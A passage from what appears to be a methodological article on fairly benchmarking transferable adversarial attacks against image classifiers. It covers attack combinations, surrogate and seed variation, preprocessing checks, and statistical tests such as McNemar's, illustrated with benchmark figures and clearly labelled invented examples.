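Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks within a category, since attacks from different categories can be combined. Zhao and colleagues also test each attack's core idea by itself. One of their experiments suggests that some attacks within a category are very closely related. They trained a classifier to identify an attack from its perturbation alone and tested it on 100 images per attack. The classifier labelled 37 NI-FGSM perturbations as MI-FGSM, and it correctly identified none from the NI-FGSM variant that looks ahead along only the latest gradient.

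Li and colleagues argue that input changes and momentum methods should be tested in combination, because an improvement over a weak baseline may disappear when the baseline is strong. They searched many combinations, using one altered copy of the image per step. The best combination used random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, random resizing, random shifts and momentum with a look-ahead. Its average success rate was 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM, with both attacks using 100 gradient evaluations. The choice of momentum method hardly mattered, since the best combinations for the three methods were within 0.04 points of each other.

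They then added other attacks to this combination. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over ten surrogates, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. This conversion is valid because every victim classified all the original images correctly.

| Attack | With I-FGSM | With the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 8.4 | 57.6 |
| ILA++ | 20.2 | 58.5 |
| NAA | 27.4 | 57.4 |

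ILA++ and NAA both change the image's features inside the surrogate. NAA more than triples the success of plain I-FGSM but adds nothing to the best combination. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from a test with I-FGSM alone that NAA improves the strongest attacks available.

Combining methods can reduce success. Adding SIM to the best combination lowered average success by 0.7 points, and adding Admix lowered it by 1.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the combined changes may make the image too unlike the surrogate's training data. But they kept each method's default settings in this search, so weaker versions of the changes might have helped.

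A paper needs to test attack methods both separately and in combination. Separate tests show which of two similar methods is better, and combined tests show whether that method still helps an attacker who already uses other techniques. The combined attack needs its own tuning, because settings that work well for each part alone may be too strong together.

### Repeat over surrogates and random seeds

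Results from a single surrogate can be misleading. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, adding LinBP to the best combination in TA-Bench raised success from 66.4% to 81.2%, making it one of the best methods in the benchmark for that surrogate. With EfficientNetV2 as the surrogate, the same addition lowered success from 47.0% to 9.9%.

Surrogates with the same architecture can also give different results. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share a design but were trained differently, and an attack made for such networks succeeded 64.1% of the time from ViT-B, 81.4% from DeiT-B and 75.3% from BEiT-B. A comparison should therefore use surrogates that differ in training as well as architecture, and report the result for each alongside the average. It should also use the same surrogates for every attack in a table. Wang and colleagues' table of attacks that modify the surrogate includes some built on ResNet-50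 and others on ViT, so a higher score there may come from the surrogate instead of the attack.

Attacks that use random noise or resizing also need several runs with different random seeds. Plain MI-FGSM has no random part, so repeated runs should give nearly identical images. The spread between seeds reflects only the random draws, so a small spread doesn't mean the result would hold on another surrogate.

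### Test saved images and report every victim

Researchers should save the adversarial images as PNG files, reload them, and check that no pixel's change exceeds the budget. They should then apply each victim model's usual preprocessing. For ResNet-50, Li and colleagues resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels and crop the central 224 by 224. Skipping this step can overstate an attack's success. For I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, average success was 13.8% without standard preprocessing and 12.2% with it.

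Wang and colleagues recommend the current torchvision weights, which the setting "DEFAULT" selects. The library's default can change, so the same setting may load a different network after an update. A paper should record the exact version of the weights.

The results table should list every victim separately and leave the surrogate out of the average. It should also give each victim's error rate on the clean images. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, one adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of the clean images. PGD's success rate against it was 22.1% and MI-FGSM's was 22.6%, so neither attack had a clear effect.

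A measure of visible change is also useful, because attacks with the same pixel limit change images by different amounts. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 24.9 decibels for MI-FGSM images and 28.1 for PGD images. These ratios correspond to typical pixel changes of about 14.6 and 10.0 levels, although both attacks had a limit of 16.

### How much a success rate can vary by chance

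A test on a limited number of images gives only an estimate of an attack's success rate. If the images are an independent random sample, the usual approximate 95% interval for a measured rate $p$ on $n$ images is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 50% success rate measured on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 percentage points. With 5,000 images, it narrows to ±1.4 points. Default attacks averaged 23.6% success in Zhang and colleagues' first test on Google's Vision API. For a single attack with that success rate on 100 images, the interval is about ±8.3 points.

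The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If none of 1,000 images succeeds, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. A common rule of thumb for this case is to set the upper 95% limit at $3/n$, which is 0.3% here. Many targeted attacks score 0.0% against defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With 1,000 images, such a score rules out only true success rates above about 0.3%.

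### Why a paired test is sharper

Researchers usually run two attacks on the same images, but comparing only the two success rates ignores this pairing. Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't help show which attack is better, so McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that attack A fools a victim on 520 of 1,000 images and attack B on 490:

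| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 460 | 60 | 520 |
| A fails | 30 | 450 | 480 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

If the attacks had used separate sets of images, the 95% interval for A's three-point lead would be about ±4.4 points. It would include zero, so the lead could easily be chance. For the paired test, write $b$ for the number of images that only A fools and $c$ for the number that only B fools. The test statistic is

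$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

If the attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and one of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time. The paired 95% interval for A's lead is about 1.2 to 4.8 points, which excludes zero. With few disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer than the chi-squared approximation used here.

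A reader cannot run this test from published success rates, because the rates do not show how many images both attacks succeeded on. Authors could publish a file that records whether each attack succeeded on each image against each victim, so that readers can run it.

The test has limits when a study covers many victims or attacks. Results for different victims are not independent, because they come from the same images. To get an interval for an average over victims, researchers can resample the images with replacement many times, keeping each image's results for all victims together, and use the spread of the recalculated averages. Comparing many attacks also produces false alarms. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists 27 gradient-based attacks, which make 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 18 apparent differences, so a study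 of this size needs a stricter threshold.

### An invented comparison at equal steps and equal cost

The following figures are invented. Two targeted attacks use the same surrogate, victim, budget and 1,000 test images. Attack A computes one gradient per step, and attack B averages ten gradients per step. Each cell gives the total gradient evaluations per image and the success rate.

| Steps | Attack A | Attack B |
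|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 gradients, 18% | 300 gradients, 34% |
| 100 | 100 gradients, 31% | 1,000 gradients, 43% |
| 300 | 300 gradients, 44% | 3,000 gradients, 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 gradients, 47% | not run |
| 3,000 | 3,000 gradients, 47% | not run |

At equal T, B leads at all three step counts where both attacks ran. A paper that used the conventional 300 steps for targeted attacks would report that B wins by 50% to 44%. The same results at equal cost give a different ranking:

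| Gradient evaluations | Attack A | Attack B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44% | 34% | A by 10 points |
| 1,000 | 47% | 43% | A by 4 points |
| 3,000 | 47% | 50% | B by 3 points |

A is the better choice at 300 or 1,000 gradients per image. B is ahead only at 3,000, where A has stopped improving. If the attacks are compared by running time instead, B could move ahead sooner, because a graphics processor can compute B's ten gradients in parallel, while A has to finish each step before starting the next.

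Showing that B's own method causes its lead at 3,000 gradients would also require B to beat a version of A that takes 300 steps and averages ten gradients at each. It would require the paired results too. If A and B disagreed on 400 images, with only B succeeding on 215 and only A on 185, McNemar's statistic would be just 2.25, and the three-point lead could be due to chance.
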